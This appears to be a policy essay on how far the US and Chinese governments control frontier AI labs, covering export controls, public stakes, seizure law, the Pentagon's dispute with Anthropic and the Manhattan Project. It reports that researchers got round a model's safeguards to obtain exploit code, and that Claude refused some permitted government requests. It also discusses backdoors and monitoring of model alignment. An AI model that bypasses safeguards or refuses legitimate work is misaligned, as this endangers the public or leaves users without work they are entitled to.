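The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had a lot to lose in this dispute, and The Cairo Review notes that the full details remain classified or contested. Amazon's role was unusual because it rents computers to Anthropic, and its researchers' finding led to the withdrawal of a customer's product.

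On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The order was about who could use a model, but it had also led Anthropic to change one of its safeguards. By the time the controls ended, the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, staff to work beside official testers, and a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research. Some of this continued nearly two years of joint testing.

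The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs a licence to export something. To reach foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the concept of a deemed export, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as sending it to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user only gets answers to questions and never sees the weights or the code. The department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

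Commerce could reply that foreign companies use a model's answers to train copies of its abilities. The essay argues that this reply is weak because the export rules treat a similar case differently. Giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of a program is not a deemed export, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

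The government would have a stronger legal case for restricting who builds the models, because an employee who works directly with the weights probably does receive the technology itself. If Commerce sent a similar letter about a model still in training, it could immediately take foreign researchers off the project, and frontier developers employ many of them. Export law may therefore give officials more control over who trains a model than over who uses it, but it gives them no obvious way to choose the model's goals.

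### Buying shares

The government can also buy shares in AI companies or accept them as a gift. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving it 5% of the company (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*), and in June 2026 President Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading laboratories. At Anthropic's May valuation, a 5% stake in that company would be worth about $48 billion.

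A stake of about 10% brings little control by itself. When the government took a stake of that size in Intel in 2025, it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. But shares can come with special rights. The same year, the government required a single "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of letting Nippon Steel buy the company. That share lets the president veto closing plants or moving production abroad. A golden share in an AI company could carry a veto over training runs or the release of model weights, so the terms of a stake would matter far more than its size.

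Kalash wants public stakes in AI companies to stay passive, held by a separate public fund with little or no voting power and no say over what models produce. One reason is that a government that profits from an AI company may hesitate to investigate it or enforce competition law against it, which is a serious problem for safety rules.

### What the steel mills decided

The Supreme Court has limited the president's power to seize companies. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and Harry Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The owners kept their shares, and the secretary told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. The companies sued. Eight weeks later the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because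 neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress had given him this power, and the workers then went on strike for 53 days.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the standard test. A president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's permission, weakest when he acts against its wishes, and uncertain when Congress has said nothing. In 1952 Congress had recently considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes. The DPA then let the president requisition property, but Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not used this power because they thought the procedure was too slow. Congress let it expire in 1953.

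The president still has one older power, under the Military Selective Service Act, to take possession of a plant if its owner refuses a compulsory order for goods meant exclusively for the armed forces. A general-purpose model with hundreds of millions of civilian users does not fit that description well, though a military version might.

The steel ruling protects AI companies less than it protected steelmakers. The government held the mills for eight weeks while the case was in court, and could then return them in much the same condition. Officials who held a company's weights and methods for eight weeks could copy them, and no judge could be sure that every copy had been destroyed. If AI were improving fast enough, a president might also be willing to seize a company and lose in court later.

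An act of Congress would remove most of the doubt. The railways are a better precedent than steel. Woodrow Wilson took control of them in December 1917 under a wartime law, and in March 1918 Congress passed another act that paid the owners an annual rent based on their recent earnings. Federal officials directed the network for just over two years, largely with its existing staff, and returned it in 1920. A similar law for AI could let the owners keep their shares, put officials in charge of training, and fix the owners' rent in advance. It could also require a licence for every frontier training run and make the companies' methods secret.

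Congress is not close to passing a law that would nationalize an AI company. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 used similar words and asked the Energy Department to develop options for Congress. The Cairo Review reads Blackburn's wording as an early sign of contingency planning, which seems right. Neither bill would itself transfer a company to the state. But a short clause could become law quickly if its supporters attached it to a bill that Congress has to pass, as happened with the DPA extension in the defence bill of December 2025.

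### Paying the owners and keeping the staff

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes, and courts usually start from the market price. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), which is close to a year of US military spending. The Defense Department's whole DPA budget request for 2027 was about $30 billion.

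The cost of compensating a company's owners would not necessarily stop a seizure in an emergency, because owners can often get their money only by suing afterwards, but it gives the government a reason to prefer milder methods. Courts rarely order compensation for a rule that merely lowers a company's value, so a licence requirement or a veto over releases would cost the Treasury very little. But taking the weights or secret methods without the shares could be expensive, because the Supreme Court recognised in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property.

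Even with enough money, the US government could struggle to staff an AI project. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept orders but excludes contracts of employment, and the Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour. Researchers could make a takeover useless if enough of them objected and left. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was reinstated within days.

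Their threat worked because Microsoft had offered them jobs. If a national project had shut down its rivals, objectors could leave the field or the country, but they couldn't join a competing lab nearby. Some would also want to stay, out of patriotism or because they thought the work would go worse without them. So resignations would limit a hostile takeover more than a negotiated one, and would matter most in the first weeks, when officials had no replacements.

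### What the US government controls in December 2026

On ownership, the position is simple. Private shareholders own the frontier developers, and the talks about public stakes have not changed that.

The companies also direct their own training runs, and there is no public sign that any US agency trains a frontier model. The nearest candidate is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. Under the order, the department must link the national laboratories' supercomputers and data, train foundation models for science, and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate research. These models and agents are specialised tools for fields such as materials and fusion. The department has turned to the companies for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among 24 organisations that signed cooperation agreements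 with it in December 2025.

Genesis could still make a later government project easier. The programme is giving public employees practice at training large models, and Argonne National Laboratory, one of the department's sites, plans a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That machine would be far too small for the frontier training runs that Belfield projected for 2030. A secret frontier run elsewhere is possible, but its chips and electricity use would be hard to hide. An intelligence agency could much more easily take a company's finished model and train it further on classified data.

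Companies and their cloud providers hold the model weights, with some copies in government facilities. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put a reasoning model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos that three nuclear weapons laboratories share, and Anthropic has installed Claude in classified systems. An agency that holds a copy can keep running the model if the company withdraws its service, but the copy does not give it the code, data or knowledge needed to train the next one.

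The US government's largest gain in control has been over the release of models. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, agencies were to write classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help officials choose those partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create a compulsory licence for developing or releasing models. It also concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but had learned dangerous goals could fall outside it.

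The order followed an existing practice. Google and Microsoft had agreed in May to give the government access to models for national security purposes, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 by a different legal route. OpenAI then "was allowed" to begin a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI complained that this kind of access process should not become the default, and both companies asked for a settled procedure. The Cairo Review describes executives who now believe that the government expects early access and continuous consultation, even though the order creates a voluntary system. The companies still formally decide when to release a model, but they have good reason to make sure that nobody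 in the government objects.

The government has also been using the models more. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos by June 2026 to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency to help. An agency that relies on a model for intelligence work will want a guarantee that the company can't switch the model off or forbid a particular operation, and the Pentagon has fought Anthropic over this.

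### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's task force could recommend changing any of these arrangements. It adopted its charter on 15 October, and its deadline is 120 days later, about 12 February 2027. The president's science advisers are to write a report for it on cybersecurity, biological risks and "model control and accountability", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is building a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

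The task force is also meant to assess what responsibility the federal government should have for AI, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. Its charter suggests a modest federal role, since industry is to remain the main manager of risk and the recommendations for government responses are to rely on existing legal powers, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The charter also allows the president to extend the task force or hand its functions to a permanent agency. The task force's plans could also change quickly because it answers directly to Trump and the White House chief of staff, as Fortune reported.

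On 3 December officials met six companies to set dates for the voluntary accord the companies had signed in September. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists a promise to introduce internal controls that monitor models' alignment and stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies are to have minimum standards for those controls in place by the end of January. The accord addresses safety work more directly than the June order did, but the companies write the standards, and a committee of each company's board reviews them.

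### How China steers its laboratories

The Chinese state has more power over private companies than the US government does, so it has less need to own them. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". Officials can steer companies through registration rules, data laws, party channels, government purchases and access to computing power, without the legal improvisation of the Fable 5 affair.

The control over release is the most formal of these. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. Much of the testing concerns political content. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers are also supposed to sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful, which includes material the party considers subversive.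 The US government has no comparable rule about the training data of commercial models.

Chinese officials can also influence training through computing power. Central state-owned companies are building large data centres, and the current five-year plan provides for government purchases and leasing of computing services, model evaluation, and national coordination of computing capacity. Officials have sometimes pressed companies over which chips they use. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that they had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's processors. Technical problems with the attempt delayed the model, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for the training.

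That kind of failure helps explain why Beijing doesn't go further. China's best laboratories depend on young engineers, foreign research contacts, commercial customers and the freedom to try unusual ideas. A takeover could drive away the people who make a company valuable. A 2025 law on the private economy reaffirms that private companies have a place in the Chinese system, and official AI plans emphasize pay, mobility and support for private firms.

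Chinese state bodies train large models, but the country's leading models come from private companies. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory both have government backing, and the state-owned China Telecom has trained a model with a trillion parameters. Local government funds have also invested in the AI company Zhipu, and state investors hold 1% stakes with special rights in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba.

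The Cairo Review finds no evidence that China's AI laboratories are deeply involved in its military industry, and contrasts them with the American companies that serve the Pentagon and the NSA. Even without such involvement, the Chinese army could run many of the best Chinese models without the companies' help or knowledge, because those models have open weights, meaning that anyone can download them. Foreign governments can do the same. Once a company has published the weights, neither it nor Beijing can withdraw the model as Washington forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

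| Power | United States, December 2026 | China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Private shareholders; talks about small public stakes | Mostly private, with some state funds and special shares |
| Training run | Companies | Companies, under state rules on data and pressure over chips |
| Weights | Companies and cloud providers, with some copies in classified systems | Companies, or anyone who downloads an open model |
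| Release | Companies, with voluntary early access and occasional state orders | Companies, after state registration for public services |
| Use | Company contracts and general law; disputed for military work | The state sets the limits |

Beijing would probably take harder measures if a company became indispensable and resisted guidance, or if a crisis over Taiwan threatened the supply of chips. Evidence that an American laboratory had crossed a dangerous threshold could have the same effect. Even then, The Cairo Review expects tighter licensing, compulsory government access and direct instructions before any formal seizure. It judges China to be further from formal nationalization than many American analysts assume, but closer to state direction in practice than the United States is.

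Chinese analysts have taken the presence of Anthropic's engineers at the NSA as proof that American labs are already part of a national security project, and many American analysts think the same of Chinese labs. Both exaggerate, but a government that believes its rival has already nationalized AI has another reason to do the same.

### From access to command

Probabilities of "nationalization" mean little unless the forecast states exactly what counts. If any federal shareholding counts, OpenAI could meet the definition by giving the government a 5% stake. If the definition requires majority ownership, it would not be met even if officials directed every training run, as they directed the railways in 1918. For judging the value of safety work, a useful question to forecast would be whether, by a given date, US officials will have legal or contractual authority to set the goals of a frontier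 model in training, or to start and stop the run.

The Cairo Review predicts that US control will grow in stages. The government would first learn what companies are doing, then gain a say over releases and access, and then take part in operations. On that scale, the United States has reached the first stage and part of the second. More meetings, more testing before release, wider use of AI models by the NSA, or a passive government stake in a company would each involve the government more without giving it control over training.

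Several changes would be better evidence of command, and outsiders could observe at least some of them:

- Officials require approval before a large training run begins, where they now ask to see a model before its release.
- The government uses the DPA to reserve chips for one developer's training, or to refuse them to its competitors. Cloud customers would notice the missing capacity even if the order were secret.
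- A contract pays for a frontier model from the start and lets officials choose its data, its goals or the moment to pause. Budget requests would have to rise from hundreds of millions of dollars to many billions.
- The researchers on a company's main training run all need security clearances. Foreign colleagues would move to other work, and publications would stop.
- The company needs official permission to use or alter its own weights.
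- Congress creates a licence for frontier training, restores a power to requisition property, or exempts a merger of the leading laboratories from antitrust law.

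## What did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show about safeguards set by a company?

Starting in autumn 2025, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to lift two limits on the military use of Claude, the company's family of frontier models. The dispute was still in court in November 2026. Officials never tried to direct a training run, but the dispute gives some evidence about which safeguards a government would keep if it directed one.

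### Two limits and a deadline

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). Since March 2025, Anthropic has also offered Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work.

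The Pentagon did not at first treat Anthropic's terms as a security problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Military users had looser terms than the public and could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks targets without human involvement.

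In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

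A military operation abroad added to the mistrust. Anthropic put media reports into the court record that identified it as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). An Anthropic executive had commented on Claude's use in the operation to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, and officials took the comment as a challenge, though it is still unclear what the executive meant. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

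On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said that other suppliers had never raised them and that none would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a security risk and the other that it was essential to national security.

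Anthropic refused, and Hegseth did not use the Defense Production Act. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave some agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations, which reached Anthropic on 4 March under two laws, were narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei read the letter as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

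The two sides were close to a deal even then, as the Pentagon's Emil Michael told Amodei in an email the same day. Michael still required only one change, according to the email, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*. He wanted to replace Anthropic's phrase "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with" in the clause on bulk collection of data.

### Two laws and two rulings

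Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. The law in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic's conduct did not fit this definition and that officials had skipped required steps.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. No official had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public, and Michael kept negotiating after the designation. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier.

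The Washington case was decided under a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt its function. On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and that the dispute over the foreign operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law does not require a bad motive.

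Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not to cover a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat.

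The rulings differ mostly because the two laws are worded differently, but the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought officials were punishing Anthropic for its speech, while the majority in Washington thought they were responding to the company's refusal to accept a contract term. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but other agencies can still use Claude.

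On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic objected in its petition that the majority read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which would cover almost any contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). That objection has some force, since every software company arranges how its product operates. On 18 November the government urged the court to deny the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

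Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Forecasts about this case deserve some caution, since Courthouse News thought after the May hearing that the panel was likely to rule that the Pentagon had overstepped its authority.

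### Who was right?

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander has to know in advance whether a system will do a lawful task. Katsas worried that a critical defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage". Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits. That arrangement could leave a missile crew waiting for the company's answer during an attack.

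Safeguards set by a company also face a democratic objection. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls such terms "reverse regulation", in which private firms set the rules for public institutions on basic questions of privacy and national security. The Pentagon said that it did not intend to use Claude for either of the forbidden purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. From its point of view, the dispute was about who decides how Claude may be used.

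Anthropic answered that it could not interfere in an operation, because once a model is running on a classified system, the company cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The two limits were promises by the customer, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer told the appeals judges the Pentagon could buy another model if it disliked the terms.

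The government had good reasons not to sign Anthropic's contract. Its reasons for also designating the company a security risk were much weaker, especially since the California record does not show which milder measures it had considered. Neither side could be sure how Claude would behave in combat. Anthropic feared that it would attack the wrong people, and the Pentagon feared that it would fail to attack legitimate targets. Changing the contract would not have resolved that uncertainty.

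### A dispute over purchasing

Throughout the dispute, Anthropic kept its weights, its staff and full control of its training runs, but it stood to lose sales. It estimated that the original measures, if they survived in full, would cost it half or more of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. It could refuse the Pentagon because it had many other customers. A company whose only permitted work was a national project would find it much harder to refuse, so Anthropic's case is a poor guide to how long a company could resist a government takeover.

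The case may also exaggerate how hostile a government would be. Personal anger and publicity made the quarrel worse, and the same two limits had been in force for about two years without trouble. Officials who object to a company's terms may still want its best model. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, Amodei discussed Mythos with White House officials, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began to use the model.

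Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the law can force a company to remove safeguards. It is also unclear whether he would have demanded only that Anthropic sign a contract without the two clauses, or also that it make Claude willing to do everything the Pentagon asked, which might have required more training.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a staff memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the deal's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, but the Pentagon could still buy from another company. As long as suppliers compete, a limit that only one company insists on will mostly affect which company gets the contract.

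### Use limits, trained values and reliability methods

News reports often describe all of Anthropic's restrictions as guardrails, but the dispute involved safeguards that work in different ways:

- Use limits are promises that the customer makes in a contract, such as the two that the Pentagon rejected.
- Trained values are tendencies that the company has put into the model weights, such as refusing to help make a biological weapon or giving weight to people's privacy.
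- Reliability methods are techniques for getting a model to behave as its developers intend, and for checking that it does. They include training procedures, evaluations and monitoring, and a developer with quite different goals could use most of them.

The Pentagon openly contested Anthropic's use limits and would not accept even two that it said it had no plans to cross. In a state-led project, the government would not need to agree to such limits unless it wanted the company's cooperation enough to offer terms.

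Claude's trained values played a less direct part in the dispute. The Pentagon's original demand was about contract terms, and it did not ask Anthropic to retrain Claude. Claude's behaviour mattered later, as evidence that Anthropic's restrictions could affect operations. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the appeals record describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence.

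Some refusals of this kind are mistakes that the company also wants to fix. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude in 2025, the model refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. Anthropic had also fine-tuned (further trained) a Claude model for classified work, according to testimony described in *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*. So the company was already adapting the model's behaviour to government customers before the dispute, and it defended far fewer restrictions than its public product has.

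Nobody in the government contested the reliability methods. Before approving each new Claude model, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers already test it with realistic prompts and compare its answers with earlier baselines and with people's answers. Claude Gov also includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores.

In his memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Claude was a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models, so the same worry applies to any model the Pentagon buys or trains. This gives the Pentagon another reason to want better evaluations and interpretability research, which would help address the worry.

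This is only weak evidence that officials would fund that research or wait for its results. They had little reason to attack reliability methods in a lawsuit about a contract, and they did not explain why their own tests were not enough to find the problems they feared. The case gives no example of the government delaying something it wanted because of a bad test result.

### Values trained in before a takeover

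Some safety researchers might hope that a model would keep its good values after the company lost control of it. If Anthropic had trained a model to care about privacy and political freedom, officials who seized the weights would get those values along with the model's abilities. The appeals ruling matters for this hope because the majority treated training as a way for a company to keep influencing a model after handing it over.

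By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Katsas reasoned that a company willing to enforce its contract limits through training might produce a model that failed when the Pentagon needed it. On this reasoning, a company still influences a model after losing access to it, because its training choices remain in the weights.

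Officials who took over a company's model could reason in the same way. They would have grounds to search for values the company had trained into it and to treat those values as interference by a former supplier, however well meant. The ruling would not require them to retrain the model, since it only lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's product, and the procurement law might not even apply to a model the government had trained itself. But at least two judges found the underlying worry reasonable.

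The officials could also use Anthropic's own methods to replace Claude's values. Anthropic's staff write a constitution, a document describing the character and principles they want Claude to have. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (Özden, 2026) explains that Claude then uses the document to produce training examples, and training on these examples changes the weights. Anthropic has not published the technical details of the current process, but its staff know them. A state-led project that kept those staff could have them repeat the process with a different constitution.

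Retraining takes time, though. Engineers cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software, so Anthropic trains a new model to replace it. Officials in a hurry might leave most of a model's values alone, at least until one of them interfered with something they wanted the model to do.

Some of a model's values are much more likely than others to interfere with government use. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon feared losing functions it considered authorized and necessary, so a refusal to help with surveillance or an attack would be an obvious candidate for removal. Honestly reporting its own mistakes, or not sabotaging its operators, would make a model more useful to almost any owner. The hardest cases are probably values that make a model safer by slowing it down, such as a habit of asking a person to confirm before it does something irreversible. An alignment researcher would probably want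 to keep that habit in a decisive system, but a commander might see it as a malfunction.

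## What happened to scientists' earlier work and influence when the US took over the atomic bomb?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic never became a takeover, so the atomic bomb is a better guide to what happens when a government absorbs a whole field of research. Physicists began the work in universities, the US government took it over between 1939 and 1942, and historians have since read most of the files. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses the bomb to argue that a government AI project is coming. The bomb's history is also evidence about how much of their earlier work and influence researchers can expect to keep after a takeover.

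### From university laboratories to the Manhattan Project

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, in December 1938. Physicists soon realised that each split might release neutrons that would split more nuclei, in a chain reaction. In 1939 and 1940 American scientists did most of their work on this in university laboratories, funded mainly by private foundations, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

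Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted the government to pay for more uranium research. He drafted Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, who set up a uranium committee in October 1939. A memorandum by Szilard was more or less the basis of the committee's early discussion. But in February 1940 the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, reported the first money, $6,000 from the Army and Navy for materials, according to the official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. When Vannevar Bush took charge of government war research that year, he barred foreign-born scientists from the committee, including the people who had persuaded Roosevelt to create it (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Early Government Support*, 2014).

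In July 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible. According to the museum's *The S-1 Committee* (2017), Briggs put its report in a safe and did not show it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, flew to the US to find out why nobody had replied, and took the findings to Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley. Bush presented them to Roosevelt on 9 October, reorganised the work in December, and handed it to the Army during 1942. General Leslie Groves took command that September. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that the government spent about $15 million in the first three years and more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

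The Manhattan Project, as the Army's programme became known, took on the scientists and used their results. Lawrence led work on one method of separating uranium, using a machine he had adapted from his particle accelerator. The plant built around it cost about a quarter of the project's budget. Szilard, who had worked out an efficient reactor layout in July 1939, became chief physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory and helped build the first working reactor there in late 1942. Glenn Seaborg's team at Berkeley had isolated plutonium in early 1941, and the project used plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb.

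Scientific work made up only 8% of the project's cost. Most of the money went on factories, and the project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. But the government could not have hired many more first-rate physicists during the war at any price, so it had little choice but to take over the existing groups and let people like Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory, keep running them. Almost everything important that the university physicists had learned was useful to the project, and they were there to apply it.

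### Would the bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered physicists at Berkeley to discuss bomb design. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that an explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction could spread through the atmosphere. Oppenheimer traveled to Michigan to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of ending humanity.

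Whether the air would ignite depends on two rates. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe the calculation as Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote it up in a classified report in 1946:

1. Estimate how often nitrogen nuclei collide at a given temperature and how likely a collision is to cause fusion. Each fusion could release up to 17.7 million electronvolts, so this gives the rate at which the air would produce energy.
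2. Estimate how fast the hot air would lose energy. The nuclei pass some of it to electrons, which give it off as x-rays, and most of the x-rays escape because air is transparent to them.
3. Divide the rate of loss by the rate of production. The three physicists called the result the safety factor. If it fell below 1, the burning could spread.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately assumed a high value. The safety factor still stayed above 1 at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter. They used a method that Teller and George Gamow had applied in 1938 to calculate how fast nuclei fuse in stars, so the safety check relied partly on open university research from before the discovery of fission.

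By Ord's account, calculations in 1942 soon convinced Teller and the others that a runaway reaction was impossible, and the project went ahead. Wiescher and Langanke are less reassuring. Hans Bethe, who headed theory at the Los Alamos laboratory, estimated that the first test would be neither hot enough nor dense enough to ignite the air, but without measurements nobody could rule it out. The written report came a year after the July 1945 test. It concluded that ignition was unreasonable to expect, but called for more work because the argument was complicated and the experimental basis was poor. In the early 1950s, measurements with a special accelerator at Oak Ridge, another of the project's sites, showed that fusion was less likely than Teller's group had assumed.

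Superiors listened to the scientists who worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but those superiors would have died with everyone else if it had. The answer was also convenient because it let the project continue without delay. Nobody knows what the government would have done during the war if the safety factor had come out close to 1, or if the physicists had disagreed about it. Teller raised the question after the government had taken charge, so the episode is evidence of how a state project treats a new safety problem, and only indirectly of whether it would keep safety work it had inherited.

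Ord criticises the scientists' check because nobody outside the project could review it and the people who made the calculations wanted the bomb to work. He suggests that the project could have asked one group to make the best possible case against going ahead, and another to repeat the analysis independently. He compares the check with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. The comparison is a little harsh, since the Bravo designers wanted an accurate prediction, whereas Teller's group exaggerated the danger on purpose. But exaggerating the danger doesn't help much if the calculation leaves out a reaction that matters.

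### Advice about what the bomb was for

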